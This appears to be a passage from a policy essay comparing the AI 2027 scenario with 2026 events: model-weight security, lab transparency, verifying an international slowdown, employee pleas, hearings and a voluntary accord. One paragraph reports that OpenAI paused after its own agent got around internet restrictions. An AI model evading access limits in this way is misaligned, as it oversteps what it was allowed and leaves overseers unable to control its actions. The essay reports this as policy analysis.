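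Companies have too little reason to prevent model theft on their own. Some security work, such as fixing shared open-source software, helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it. AI Frontiers argues that no single company could afford the highest of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which protects against the world's best attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as meeting the second level. In the scenario, OpenBrain has reached the third when China steals Agent-2.

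Releasing a model would not protect its weights, so AI Frontiers calls for better security and more government insight. It proposes that the government require information about internal models, test them earlier in development and share intelligence about foreign hackers. It also suggests that key staff might need security clearances.

In AI 2027, security measures against China also make it less likely that the American public will learn what OpenBrain is doing. After the theft, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires employees to have security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires those sympathetic to AI safety for fear that they might blow the whistle. One spy nevertheless stays in place until August.

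A lab can avoid much of this conflict by protecting the weights and publishing most other information. In July 2026, Kokotajlo said that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By then, the AI Futures Project was also recommending a new plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China.

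Inspectors might not need much new technology to check such an agreement. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* points out that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could learn a lot if they were allowed to read those records. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, compares tools for verifying what AI companies tell each other with those used in nuclear arms control. Either approach would let outsiders learn about a model without obtaining the model itself.

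### Did knowledge lead to action in 2026?

The press reported widely on unreleased models in 2026, so the year is a rough test of whether knowledge leads to action. It did lead to requests for action. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Clark summed up the mood as "After the warning shots come the pleas". The employees asked for the government to be able to slow research, which is a more modest request than an immediate pause.

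IFP adds that AI could still improve much faster than it does today under a "paced" approach, and that pacing need not slow the spread of existing abilities. *Beware delaying public deployment* takes a similar position, also favoring limits on development over limits on release.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier development. The news agency ANI reported three proposals: evaluators embedded in the labs, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, the only one it could carry out alone.

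OpenAI's pause that month is stronger evidence than a letter or an essay, because the company lost research time. Anthropic has also said it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. But OpenAI paused after its own agent got around internet restrictions, and the company knew about this before the public did. Two months of bad publicity about the Hugging Face attack may have made OpenAI more cautious, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

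Lawmakers had several chances to learn about the risks. On 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that members' worries ranged from federal workers' use of chatbots to models that might refuse to help the military kill. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported plans for an hour-long bipartisan session on 16 September with three prominent experts on AI risk. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later, according to the AI Futures Project.

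President Trump nevertheless refused to slow AI development, saying in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Days later, he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. The President in the race ending makes a similar choice, so that part of the story doesn't seem to depend on the public being uninformed.

The federal government used its power over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but in both cases it restricted who could use the model and let development continue. *Beware delaying public deployment* implies that this made things worse by widening the gap between internal and public models. This is a problem for the case for openness, because when a model alarms people, a government's easiest response is to stop its release, even if the greater danger is inside the lab.

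State laws did more to address internal use, but California and New York enacted theirs before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The announcement could have significantly influenced only the Illinois law, which was signed in July.

### What 2026 can't settle

Nobody can know how 2026 would have gone if the labs had disclosed nothing. There might have been no accord, no promise of embedded evaluators and no hearings, so a weak response to public information doesn't show that the information was useless. The information was also incomplete. METR's report, for instance, left out much of the evidence on why Anthropic's research had sped up.

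The stakes were also lower than in the scenario. Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of development, a speedup that would not have alarmed the White House in AI 2027. A President who refuses to slow down in 2026 might agree once AI was visibly doing most of the research, or he might refuse more firmly because America's lead over China would seem more valuable.

The accord came 175 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which gives some idea of how long politics takes. If OpenBrain published its results for Agent-2 on 1 February 2027, an equally slow response would come in late July, before Agent-4 exists. If the public first learned of them from the October leak, the response would come in the spring of 2028, a few months after superintelligence. Governments can act faster in an emergency, as the Fable 5 order shows, but that order concerned a single product and used powers that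 officials already had. An agreement between companies or countries takes longer to negotiate, so information about a model is much more useful in February than in October.
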